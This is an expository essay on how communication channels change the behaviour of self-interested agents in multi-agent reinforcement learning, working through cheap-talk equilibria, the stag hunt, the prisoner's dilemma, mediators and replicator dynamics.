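# How communication changes the behaviour of self-interested agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning

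## The question and the concepts it needs

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes part of the environment, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Researchers often add a communication channel so that agents can send each other signals, which the receivers use as extra input. In most of this work, all agents receive the same reward, so a sender gains nothing by misleading the others, and the main difficulty is learning a common code.

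The effect of communication is less clear when each agent has its own reward. A self-interested agent maximises its own reward and puts no weight on the rewards of others. It can use messages to inform, but it can also mislead or stay silent, and a partner with some experience of it may start to ignore its messages. If several self-interested agents already share an environment, it is not obvious whether giving them a channel would change their behaviour. We might expect it to, because talking helps people coordinate. But we might also expect a promise that nobody can enforce to have no influence on an agent that considers only its own payoff.

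### Games, policies and learners

The usual formal model is the stochastic game. *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) formulates it for agents with individual rewards. At each time step, every agent i receives an observation of the environment's state, chooses an action and collects its own reward r_i. The state and all the agents' actions determine the probabilities of the next state. Agent i tries to maximise its return, the sum r_i(0) + γ r_i(1) + γ² r_i(2) + …, where the discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action, given what the agent has observed.

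This model can already include a communication channel. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that matches the vocabulary of game theory to that of reinforcement learning, treats a message as an additional action that affects only what other agents observe. If sending a message carries no reward penalty, adding a channel creates a second stochastic game with the same physical actions and rewards but more policies to choose from. We can then study the effect of communication by comparing the two games.

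In a zero-sum game, the payoffs always add up to zero or another constant, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In a general-sum game, the players' interests partly overlap and partly conflict. Adversarial multi-agent reinforcement learning is training among agents whose rewards conflict, in either kind of game. These agents need not be hostile. Blumenkamp and Prorok stress that their manipulative agents simply disregard the rewards of others. When one agent (the sender) holds information and sends a message, and another (the receiver) acts on it, theorists measure their conflict of interest by b, the distance between the outcomes they prefer.

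A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, such that no agent can raise its own expected return by changing only its own policy. The definition does not guarantee that learning agents will reach one. Independent learners each update their own policy from their own reward while the others do the same. Researchers usually justify using single-agent algorithms on them by treating the other agents as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is correct when the other agents' policies are fixed and wrong when those agents are also learning. Experimenters can make it correct by using frozen partners, agents whose policies stay fixed while another agent learns against them. Such experiments measure how well one agent can exploit partners that do not adapt, but not whether the exploitation lasts. In Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiments, it did not last once the partners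 could train again.

### Two small games

In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose to hunt either a stag, which they can catch only together, or a hare, which either can catch alone. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first, then the column player's.

| | Hunts stag | Hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Hunts hare | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both agents hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. The stag equilibrium pays more but is fragile. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag pays 9p on average and hunting hare pays 8p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + p, so stag is better only when p exceeds 7/8. Against a partner that picks at random, stag earns 4.5 and hare 7.5. The game also illustrates why independent learning is hard, since a small change in the partner's behaviour can change the best reply. When p is 0.9 the best reply is stag (8.1 against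 7.9), but if the partner drifts to 0.8 it is hare (7.8 against 7.2). Game theorists call the hare outcome risk-dominant and the stag outcome payoff-dominant. Garrido-Merchán lists selecting the risk-dominant outcome among the known failures of noisy independent learning.

Each hunter earns more if the other hunts stag, whether it hunts stag itself (9 rather than 0) or hare (8 rather than 7). A hunter that intends to hunt hare therefore still wants its partner to expect it to hunt stag, so honest and dishonest senders both want to announce that they will hunt stag.

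The prisoner's dilemma is harsher.

| | Cooperates | Defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. The only equilibrium is therefore mutual defection, although both players prefer mutual cooperation. A game like this, where each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate, is a social dilemma. The stag hunt does not quite meet this definition, because a hunter who abandons a joint stag hunt loses a point.

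### Four things a channel could change

If the players get one round of talk before they act, with two possible messages, A and B, a strategy has three parts: which message to send, what to do on hearing A, and what to do on hearing B. Neither message means anything in advance. Each part has two options, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strategies instead of 2. (With m messages there are m × 2^m, so four messages give 64.) In the stag hunt, ASH is the strategy that sends A, hunts stag on hearing A and hunts hare on hearing B. The full list is ASS, ASH, AHS, AHH, BSS, BSH, BHS and BHH.

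The number of possible pairings rises from 4 to 64, but every pairing still ends in one of the four cells of the original table. The channel lets players make their actions depend on a signal without adding new payoffs. Two ASH hunters catch the stag and earn 9 each, while an ASH hunter that meets BHH hears B, hunts hare and safely earns 7. This kind of strategy is riskier in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player that cooperates only on hearing A earns 3 against another player using the same strategy but earns nothing against one that sends A and defects.

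Four of the eight strategies (ASS, AHH, BSS, BHH) ignore the messages they receive. If everyone ignores messages, senders have no reason to make them informative. This is a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and receivers ignore them. A communication channel can therefore always fail to affect behaviour. When it does affect behaviour, it can do so in four ways, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

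Communication may change the set of equilibria, and whether it does can be calculated. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the better action after every possible message, so talk makes no new outcome stable.

If the set contains several outcomes, the channel may affect which one learners reach. In a stag hunt, agents can reach either the stag or the hare outcome without communicating, but a signal might change how often they reach each one from many different initial policies. An equilibrium's basin of attraction consists of the starting points that lead to it. Skyrms (2002), in *Signals, Evolution and the Explanatory Power of Transient Information*, found that free signals before play considerably change the size of these basins in stag hunts.

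The course of learning can also differ, with policies settling quickly, slowly or never. They might cycle, for example, if receivers come to trust a signal, senders learn to abuse that trust, and receivers stop listening until the signal becomes harmless enough for trust to grow again. In "uncoupled" learning, no agent's update rule uses the other agents' payoffs, and no such rule can guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Garrido-Merchán lists these impossibility results among the correspondences that fail.

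Finally, a channel may change how rewards are divided. Two agents can earn the same total with and without messages, while one of them gets a larger share when they communicate. Communication can also affect those who take no part in it. For example, if two sellers' agents use messages to agree on a higher price, buyers pay more.

The second and third of these are easy to overlook if one considers only equilibria. Garrido-Merchán argues that an informative protocol which is not an equilibrium of the game will not survive training, whatever the agents' architecture. That is plausible when training converges, but a protocol that disappears can still affect where training ends up. In Skyrms's models, much of the effect on the basins of attraction comes from transient information, which signals carry for a while, steering the population, but no longer carry by the time it settles. The final policies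 alone would therefore make the channel look useless.

Whether a message has any influence and who benefits from it are separate questions. Information transfer is any dependence of the receiver's action on what the sender knows, whoever benefits. Manipulation is information transfer, or misinformation, that benefits one side and leaves the other worse off than if no message had been sent. Showing that transfer has occurred takes some care. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, repeat a warning from Ryan Lowe and colleagues that a drop in performance when a channel is switched off is weak evidence of transfer, since the channel's extra network capacity may have helped the agents learn without carrying any message. They distinguish positive signalling, where messages reflect what the sender observes or does, from positive listening,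 where messages alter what the receiver does. Positive signalling can occur without positive listening if the receiver ignores the messages.

### Kinds of channel

"Communication" covers channels that differ in what they let agents do to each other. Five properties matter most.

- Cost. A message may be free or carry a price. A price that an honest sender can afford and a dishonest one cannot makes the message believable, which is what economists mean by signalling in the narrow sense.
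- Commitment. On a binding channel a message commits its sender, as with an offer that takes effect once the other side accepts it. A sender can also commit to a reporting rule before it learns the facts. Game theorists call that case Bayesian persuasion.
- Verifiability. The receiver, or some third party, may or may not be able to check a message against the facts.
- Audience. A message may go to one chosen agent or to everyone, and rivals may overhear it.
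- Meaning. The symbols may have a meaning from the start, or only acquire one during training.

Cheap talk is communication through messages that are free to send, non-binding and unverifiable. Lazaridou and Baroni take these three properties from the economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin, and use them to explain why agents with divergent interests can lie. They also describe an experiment in which Kris Cao and colleagues gave negotiating agents both a cheap-talk channel and a binding channel for formal proposals. The self-interested agents coordinated only through the proposals.

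Whether a message counts as a lie depends on what it means. Language-model agents, whose actions and messages come from a large language model, start out with English, so their messages can be false from the first round. When agents invent their own code, its signals have no meaning at first. These agents can deceive only by sending a signal that receivers have learned to associate with a different situation, so some honest use has to come first.

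The way agents are trained can also undermine their self-interest. When messages are continuous vectors, training can pass error signals back through the channel, from the receiver's network into the sender's. Lazaridou and Baroni observe that this effectively turns the agents into one large network. The sender is then trained partly to reduce the receiver's errors, whatever its nominal reward. When agents use discrete symbols and learn separately, each learns only from its own reward. It is therefore worth checking which signals trained the sender when a study reports a positive result about communication between "self-interested" agents.

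### Where the literature poses the question

Economists have had formal models of talk under conflicting interests since Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 paper. Twenty years later, Skyrms still had to argue against the view that cheap talk is insignificant outside games of pure common interest. Researchers in deep reinforcement learning took up the question later still. In a section of their 2020 survey on self-interested and competing agents, Lazaridou and Baroni noted that most work on deep agents assumed cooperation and that theory does not guarantee meaningful communication once incentives diverge. The two experiments they reported, Cao's and one by Natasha Jaques and colleagues on social dilemmas, both had negative results for plain cheap talk.

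Blumenkamp and Prorok wrote in the same year of a "dearth of work" on whether agents can learn non-cooperative communication. Their main experiment trained one self-interested agent against a frozen team, so they left much of the question posed above to future work: developing schemes to optimise all agents together, studying equilibria, and testing other proportions of cooperative and self-interested agents.

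*Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says it is still difficult for communication to emerge among independent learners in non-cooperative environments, because of free-riding and deceptive signalling. *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses cooperative test tasks and lists competitive and mixed environments among the open challenges. In competitive environments, agents have to coordinate with their own team while hiding sensitive information from opponents. In mixed ones, the protocol has to adapt as alliances shift.

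Surveys give a rough idea of the imbalance. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Language*, reviewed 181 publications from a literature search of June 2024. Most used fully cooperative settings, a few were semi-cooperative, with individual rewards alongside shared ones, and only one had agents compete with no common goal. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, covers 29 publications and treats communication throughout as a means to cooperation. His outlook calls for better benchmarks and for robustness to delayed or noisy messages, but the survey does not discuss deception. At least one area of research on language-model agents has a similar slant. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, surveys eighteen works, with a cut-off in July 2026, on agents that exchange internal model states instead of text in order to collaborate better.

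These counts are limited evidence, because Wittner set out to find cooperation mechanisms and a survey of emergent language leaves out most of economics. Peters and colleagues suggest that the fully competitive case is so rare because deceptive language would be the only advantageous strategy there, which makes a language unlikely to emerge at all. That may well be right for zero-sum games, but it has little bearing on general-sum games such as the stag hunt, where the players can gain from understanding each other. Peters and colleagues also think that some competition might be vital for agents to learn to use and detect lies.

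## What equilibrium theory allows

Suppose a firm has to give a new employee either a demanding job or an easy one, and only she knows how able she is. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use this example to describe two extremes. If she would enjoy the demanding job only if she is able, and the easy one only if she is not, she has no reason to lie, and the firm can simply ask her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless, she will claim to be able either way, and the firm learns nothing. In both cases she can make either claim without penalty and the firm cannot verify it, but only in the first does the job she wants depend on her ability.

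Most conflicts of interest lie somewhere between these extremes. The standard model of them comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982).

### A sender with a bias

A state t is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The sender observes t and sends a message to the receiver, which does not see t and chooses an action a. The receiver's loss is (a − t)², so it wants the action to equal the state. The sender's loss is (a − t − b)², so it wants the action to exceed the state by b. For example, t might be the right amount to spend on a public project, and the sender might favour spending a little more. In equilibrium, the sender picks the best message given how the receiver responds to each one, and the receiver picks the best action given what each message reveals.

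Full honesty is not an equilibrium. If the receiver believed every report, a sender in state t would report t + b, get exactly the action it wants and cut its loss from b² to zero. Discounting the reports does not help. Farrell and Rabin point out that if the receiver subtracts some amount c from every claim, the sender can add c to its exaggeration.

An equilibrium can support vague messages even when it cannot support precise ones. Suppose the receiver only ever takes one of a few actions. The sender can then no longer obtain t + b exactly, so it chooses the message whose action is closest to t + b. It can still exaggerate, but only by moving to the next action up, which may overshoot. Between two neighbouring actions, the sender prefers the higher one exactly when t + b is above their midpoint. The states that lead to a given message therefore form an interval. If the receiver learns only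 that t lies between t_{i−1} and t_i, its best action is the midpoint, (t_{i−1} + t_i)/2.

At the boundary t_i, the sender must be indifferent between the action for the interval below and the action for the interval above. Its preferred action t_i + b must then lie halfway between the two midpoints:

t_i + b = ½ [ (t_{i−1} + t_i)/2 + (t_i + t_{i+1})/2 ]

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

t_{i+1} − t_i = (t_i − t_{i−1}) + 4b

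Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. Messages about low states are therefore fairly precise, while messages about high states are vague because a sender with an upward bias is tempted to misuse them.

If there are N intervals and the first has length L, the lengths add up to NL + 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) = NL + 2N(N − 1)b. This sum must equal 1, so L can be positive only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

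When this condition holds, L = 1/N − 2(N − 1)b, and the boundaries are t_i = iL + 2i(i − 1)b.

When b = 1/20, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so three is the maximum. The first interval has length 1/3 − 1/5 = 2/15, and the next two have lengths 5/15 and 8/15, so the boundaries are at 2/15 and 7/15. As a check, a sender at 2/15 wants the action 0.183, which is 0.117 away from each of the two nearest actions, 0.067 and 0.3.

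The probability that t falls in an interval of length d is d, and the variance of t within that interval is d²/12. The receiver's expected loss is therefore the sum of d³/12 over all the intervals. The sender's expected loss is always higher by b², which is 0.0025 here.

| Equilibrium at b = 1/20 | Boundaries | Receiver's actions | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One interval (babbling) | none | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.086 |
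| Two intervals | 2/5 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| Three intervals | 2/15, 7/15 | 0.067, 0.3, 0.733 | 0.016 | 0.018 |

Both agents do better with more intervals, so this communication is not manipulation even though the sender is biased. The receiver knows which states lead to each message and corrects for the bias, so the sender does not raise the average action, which stays at 0.5 in all three equilibria. The sender's incentive to try makes its messages less precise, which leaves both agents worse off.

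An equilibrium with two intervals requires b < 1/4, because the lower interval has length 1/2 − 2b, which shrinks to zero as b approaches 1/4. If b is 1/4 or more, the sender wants the action to be too high by at least a quarter of the whole range. It then cannot credibly say anything about the state in a single message, so no informative single-message equilibrium exists.

Every equilibrium consists of intervals, and the number of intervals is bounded. Wolitzky (2024) proves both claims in *Lecture 4*, part of a graduate course at MIT. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem and supplied a correct proof.

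The result that honesty must fail depends on the state being continuous. Simulated agents often have only a handful of states to talk about, and Wolitzky shows that full honesty can then survive a small bias, because the sender cannot exaggerate by an arbitrarily small amount. If the states are a distance d apart, the smallest possible exaggeration is d, and the sender gains nothing from it as long as the bias b is at most d/2. With the four states 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, honesty is stable up to b = 1/8. At b = 3/16 it fails, because a sender in state 0 can cut its loss from 9/256 to 1/256 by claiming to be in state 1/4. Honest communication between slightly misaligned agents in a small simulated game is therefore consistent with the theory.

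The model also has only one dimension. Wolitzky gives an example from Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will buy at most one. The seller only wants to make a sale. It knows what each good is worth to the buyer, and the two values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The buyer's reward from not buying is also uniform between 0 and 1, and only the buyer knows it. The seller cannot credibly praise both goods, but it can credibly say which one is better, since it does not care which one it sells. The chance of a sale then rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and both sides gain. Wolitzky doubts that equilibria of this kind are robust, because a seller with even a slight preference for selling one good would probably base its message on that preference instead of on which good is better.

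### Two opponents

The slides *Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) list some common interest between sender and receiver as a necessary condition for meaningful talk, which "naively" rules out communication with enemies. A short proof makes this claim exact for two players whose payoffs always sum to zero.

By the minimax theorem, every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value v. The first player has a strategy that earns at least v on average whatever the second does, and the second has a strategy that holds the first to at most v on average. If the players can also exchange messages that don't directly affect payoffs, before or during the game, the first player can send random noise, ignore everything it hears and play its old strategy. The noise carries no information, so any response to it amounts to a strategy the second player already had without messages, and the first player still earns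 at least v. The second player can likewise send noise, ignore what it hears and hold the first to at most v, so the game with messages also has value v.

In a simple guessing game, a sender sees how a fair coin landed and a receiver has to guess the result. The receiver wins if it guesses correctly; otherwise the sender wins. The receiver can guarantee itself a 1/2 chance of winning by guessing at random, and the sender can prevent it from doing better by sending messages that don't depend on the coin. If the sender instead named the wrong side 60% of the time, a receiver that noticed could guess the opposite of what it was told and win 60% of the time.

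The proof concerns the payoffs players can guarantee themselves, which may differ from what they get while still learning. A receiver has this guarantee if it ignores the channel. Once it starts to listen, it loses the guarantee, and a sender can exploit it until it learns better. The proof also requires exactly opposed payoffs. Wolitzky notes that the result does not extend to every game in which sender and receiver merely rank the actions in opposite orders, since they may still differ in how much they care about the gap between one action and the next.

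### Teammates and an eavesdropper

The argument fails with three players, even if the payoffs still sum to a constant. Suppose two teammates and an opponent each choose heads or tails at the same time. The teammates win 1 each if they choose the same side and the opponent chooses the other. Otherwise the opponent wins.

Without communication, the teammates choose independently, the first choosing heads with probability p and the second with probability q. If the opponent chooses tails, the team wins with probability pq, and if the opponent chooses heads, it wins with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). An opponent that knows p and q can limit the team to the smaller of these two probabilities. The product of the two is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is never more than 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so the smaller is never more than 1/4. The teammates can guarantee 1/4 by each flipping a fair coin.

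If the first teammate can send the second a private message, it can flip a coin and report the result, and both can play accordingly. They then always match, and the opponent can only guess their choice, so they win with probability 1/2. They cannot guarantee more, because an opponent that picks at random differs from them only half the time. The channel therefore lowers the opponent's chance of winning from 3/4 to 1/2. The opponent cannot neutralise the channel by ignoring it, as either side could in the two-player case, because it receives no messages.

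If the opponent overhears the message, the advantage disappears. After any message, the opponent knows as much about the first teammate's plan as the second teammate does. Any randomness left in the teammates' choices is independent, so the calculation with p and q applies again, and the opponent can hold them to 1/4. If the teammates keep following the message, they never win, because the opponent copies the announced side.

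The private message helps because it gives the teammates shared randomness that the opponent cannot see. They would also win half the time without a channel if they had secretly agreed on a sequence of coin flips beforehand. If the opponent overhears the message with probability r, teammates that always follow it still win with probability (1 − r)/2, which is better than independent play when r is below 1/2.

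A wider audience can also make a message more credible. Wolitzky describes a sender that is biased upwards relative to one receiver and downwards relative to another. Exaggerating would help it with the first receiver but hurt it with the second, so it may tell the truth in public even though it would not tell either receiver the truth in private.

### Promises and plans

Agents talk about what they intend to do as well as about facts they know, and this raises a difficulty because the speaker controls whether a stated intention comes true. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it, and self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. When two people want to eat together and one of them says "I'm off to Eatery 2", the message is both. A promise to cooperate in the prisoner's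 dilemma is neither, because the speaker would defect even if believed, and wants to be believed whatever it plans.

In the stag hunt, the message "I will hunt stag" is self-committing but not self-signalling. It is self-committing because a hunter that expects its partner to believe the message does best to hunt stag. It is not self-signalling because a hunter that intends to hunt hare also wants its partner to believe the message. Robert Aumann, in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), used this game to argue that the listener learns nothing from this message, since every hunter would send it whatever they planned to do. On this argument, even an explicit agreement to hunt stag should not change behaviour.

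Farrell and Rabin accepted that the message is not self-signalling but suspected that talk would still "do a good deal" to get the hunters to choose stag. In a more specific reply in 1988, Farrell had found Aumann's criticism compelling if a player decides on its action before its message. It is less clear that the criticism holds when the player chooses its message first, because a player that expects to be believed then has a reason to hunt stag.

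Experiments with people support both sides. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) had students in Barcelona play three versions of the stag hunt over ten periods with changing partners. In each pair, one student could first send a written note saying which action they intended to take. With notes, both players chose the efficient action in 86% of pairs across the three versions, compared with 13% to 21% without notes, depending on the version. When senders had to choose their action before writing the note, behaviour came closer to Aumann's prediction and did not differ dramatically from behaviour without communication. In a prisoner's dilemma that Charness ran as a control, 79% of the notes promised cooperation, but only about 10% of all choices were cooperative.

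*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) found a much weaker effect. Half of the 160 subjects announced their intentions to each other simultaneously by computer, and the other half played without announcements. In a game with Aumann's structure, announcements raised the share of efficient outcomes from 5.5% to 18.5%. In a similar game where the safe action paid the same whatever the partner did, so nobody gained from a false promise, the share rose from 2% to 70%.

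Hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner does so with a probability above 7/8, and the same threshold applies to the efficient action in the Manchester game. After both players had announced that action, fewer than half of the choices there matched the announcement, so it was reasonable to distrust it. In Charness's version, which used Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten, 79 of the 89 senders who announced the efficient action took it (89%), just enough to make believing them worthwhile. Both trust and distrust can be self-confirming, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one a population will settle into. The two experiments also differed in medium and in how many players spoke, so we cannot tell exactly what caused the different outcomes.

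In the stag hunt, both hunters prefer the same equilibrium. In the battle of the sexes, two partners want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other a boxing match. If they meet, each gets 2 at their favourite event and 1 at the other. If they don't meet, both get nothing. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied firms that face the same kind of choice when deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. He found that talk achieves partial coordination, but never complete coordination if the firms' interests conflict even slightly.

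If the couple cannot talk and neither has priority, each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3 and expects a payoff of 2/3. Suppose instead that they announce a choice simultaneously, follow the announcements if they match, and otherwise play as before. In the symmetric equilibrium, each announces their own favourite with probability 4/5, and the expected payoff rises to 14/15, or 0.93. Allowing a second round after a mismatch raises it to 0.996, and further rounds bring it closer to 1. Most of the benefit of coordinating is still lost to bargaining, since letting a fair coin decide where they both go would give each of them an expected payoff of 1.5.

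### Lotteries, mediators and longer conversations

The couple could simulate a fair coin toss by talking. Each says "odd" or "even" at the same moment, and they go to the opera if the answers match and to the boxing if they differ. If one of them answers at random, the two outcomes are equally likely whatever the other says, so neither can rig it. Game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery. Farrell and Rabin accept that such "fair" equilibria exist but do not expect them to emerge from ordinary talk, because they think each player would argue for their favourite outcome.

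A mediator can sometimes achieve more. Suppose a trusted device picks a combination of actions at random, from a distribution π that everyone knows, and privately tells each player only its own part. If no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey, π is a correlated equilibrium. For player i, every recommended action a_i and every alternative a_i′, the condition is

Σ π(a_i, a_−i) [ u_i(a_i, a_−i) − u_i(a_i′, a_−i) ] ≥ 0

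where the sum runs over the possible actions a_−i of the others, and u_i is player i's payoff. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies this condition, and so does every lottery between Nash equilibria, but there can be further solutions. The game of chicken has some.

| | Yields | Insists |
|---|---|---|
| Yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Insists | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the device chooses each of the three cells other than 0, 0 with probability 1/3, a player told to insist knows that the other was told to yield, so it obeys and gets 7 instead of 6. A player told to yield knows that the other is equally likely to have been told to yield or insist. Obeying gives it (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average, and disobeying gives it (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both players therefore obey, and each gets 5 on average. The game's Nash equilibria give the players 2 and 7, 7 and 2, or an average of 14/3 each (about 4.67) if both randomise.

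Two players that only talk to each other cannot reach 5 each. Both hear everything that is said, so when the talking stops they must play one of the original Nash equilibria. Their talk can determine which one, but unlike the mediator's private recommendations, it cannot leave one player knowing something that the other does not.

A communication equilibrium extends this idea to agents with private information. The agents first report what they know to the mediator, which then sends each of them a private recommendation. In equilibrium, no agent can gain by misreporting, disobeying the recommendation, or doing both. Farrell and Rabin explain that a mediator can help because it can promise to pass on one agent's information only if the other's report makes it safe to do so, which is hard to arrange in an open conversation.

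In the Crawford–Sobel game, a longer conversation can improve on a single message, even without a mediator. Wolitzky presents an example by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan with b = 1/10. The best equilibrium with one message splits the range at 3/10 and gives the receiver a loss of 0.0308. In the longer conversation, the sender first reveals whether t is above 1/5. If it is, a jointly controlled lottery lets the conversation continue with probability 5/9. If the conversation continues, the sender reveals whether t is above 2/5.

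Such a split would not be stable without the lottery, because a sender at 1/5 wants the action 0.3 and could be sure of getting it by claiming a higher state. With the lottery, a sender who makes that claim faces a 4/9 chance that the conversation ends early, in which case the receiver knows only that t is above 1/5 and chooses 0.6. The sender's expected loss from the claim is then 4/9 × 0.3² = 0.04, the same as its loss from admitting to a low state and getting 0.1. The receiver's loss falls by under 3%, to 0.0300, and Wolitzky reports that even an optimal mediator could not reduce it further at this level of conflict.

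Longer talk matters more when the conflict is larger. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) explain in *Straight Talk* that with two rounds, informative equilibria exist up to b = 1/√8, or about 0.354, whereas with a single message they exist only below b = 1/4. For b between 1/8 and 1/√8, they show that every additional round improves the best equilibrium within the class they study, in which at most one branch of the conversation continues at each step. It is an open question whether some other kind of conversation could convey anything beyond 1/√8. At b ≥ 1/2, not even a mediator can improve on babbling.

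Robert Aumann and Sergiu Hart analysed conversations with any number of rounds in games with finitely many states and actions, where only one player has private information. They showed that the players need only alternate between messages from the informed player and jointly controlled lotteries, and they described geometrically which payoffs such conversations can reach. Chen and colleagues call this characterisation "as beautiful as it is intractable" in a setting like theirs, so for most games it does not give numbers to compare with a simulation.

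### Which equilibrium?

All these results describe equilibria that agents could sustain if they reached them. One of these equilibria is always babbling, in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Sobel (2007) stresses in *Signaling Games* that this holds even when sender and receiver have identical interests.

Theorists have looked for principles that would rule out babbling. In games with costly signals, they usually rule out equilibria by asking what a receiver should infer from a message that nobody sends in equilibrium. Sobel explains that this fails for cheap talk because a babbling sender can choose at random among all its messages, which leaves none unused. Farrell proposed a stricter test that allows a sender to invent a new message with an obvious meaning, but it rejects too much. No equilibrium of the Crawford–Sobel game with an upward bias passes it.

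A milder condition by Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Joel Sobel does better. It rejects an equilibrium if a sender in the lowest state would rather prove the state than accept the action it gets in that equilibrium. At b = 1/20 this sender wants the action 0.05. Proving the state would get it the action 0, which is closer to 0.05 than the 0.5 it gets under babbling or the 0.2 it gets with two intervals. With three intervals it gets 0.067, which is closer still, so only the three-interval equilibrium passes. The condition is plausible because a sender known to exaggerate should be credible when it admits to the lowest state, provided the receiver understands the admission.

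Farrell and Rabin make the same assumption when they call babbling "absurd" in their example of the willing employee. They argue that people who share a language start from the literal meaning of a message and then ask whether it is credible. But they concede that there is no intrinsic reason for noises to correlate with what the speaker knows, and that babbling might look like the most natural outcome without a shared language. Agents that have to invent their own code start training without one. Language-model agents share a language, but Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, point out that neither the theory nor the experiments with people settle what to expect from them.

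A simulation can therefore contradict equilibrium theory only by showing more communication than the theory allows. If agents with b = 1/20 and a single message settled permanently on four intervals, at least one of them would be failing to maximise its own reward. If they ignored each other, they would also be in equilibrium, but the receiver's loss would be about five times as large as with three intervals.

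## Evolution and simple learning rules

Equilibrium theory lists the outcomes that agents could sustain. Which of them a population reaches depends on how its members change their behaviour, and the simplest model of such change comes from biology. In replicator dynamics, each member of a large population plays a fixed strategy against randomly chosen partners, and strategies that earn more than average become more common. If x_i is the share of the population using strategy i, f_i is that strategy's average payoff and f̄ is the average payoff of the whole population, then

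dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄)

Agents in this model do not reason about each other. A strategy that no agent uses stays unused, so modellers introduce new strategies as rare mutants.

Nearly the same equation describes some reinforcement learners. In Q-learning, an agent keeps an estimate Q_i of the payoff from each option i and moves it a little towards each new reward. Under the common softmax rule, it picks option i with probability proportional to exp(Q_i/τ), so a lower "temperature" τ means less exploration. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) shows that the agent's choice probabilities follow replicator dynamics with f_i − τ ln x_i in place of f_i, after a simplification that does not affect where learning can come to rest. The extra term favours options the agent rarely tries.

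### The secret handshake

In a population of defectors, everyone exploits a lone cooperator. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games*, described a mutant that avoids this using a "secret handshake". The mutant sends a signal that the defectors don't use, cooperates with partners that send the same signal, and defects against everyone else.

Suppose everyone in the prisoner's dilemma sends message B and defects whatever they hear. In the three-letter notation used earlier, these natives play BDD and the handshaker plays ACD. A mimic, ADD, sends A and always defects. The table shows what each row strategy earns against each column strategy.

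| Prisoner's dilemma | Meets native | Meets handshaker | Meets mimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native (BDD) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Handshaker (ACD) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Mimic (ADD) | 1 | 5 | 1 |

If handshakers make up a share h of the population and mimics a share m, natives earn 1 on average, handshakers earn 1 + 2h − m, and mimics earn 1 + 4h. Without mimics, handshakers earn more than natives and take over. But a mimic earns 5 from a handshaker, while another handshaker would earn 3, and mimics do better than handshakers in every mixture. Once mimics appear, they spread until the handshakers are gone and everyone defects again. Starting a new handshake with the same signal is then harder, because handshakers earn more than natives only if their share is above m/2.

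The process can restart if signalling slightly lowers the sender's payoff. Natives then do better than mimics because both defect but only mimics signal. As the mimics die out, the signal falls out of use and a few new handshakers can succeed with it. In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya (2001) introduced handshakers whose signal reduces their payoff and showed that cooperation occurs a positive fraction of the time even as mutations become vanishingly rare.

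In the stag hunt, the same three strategies are BHH, ASH and AHH.

| Stag hunt | Meets native | Meets handshaker | Meets mimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native (BHH) | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Handshaker (ASH) | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Mimic (AHH) | 7 | 8 | 7 |

Here a mimic earns 8 from a handshaker, while another handshaker would earn 9, so a few mimics cannot invade a population of handshakers. Mimics can still win if there are enough of them at the start. Handshakers earn 7 + 2h − 7m and mimics earn 7 + h, so handshakers earn more only when they outnumber mimics by more than seven to one. Under replicator dynamics, the ratio h/m grows if it starts above 7 and shrinks if it starts below 7, whatever the number of natives.

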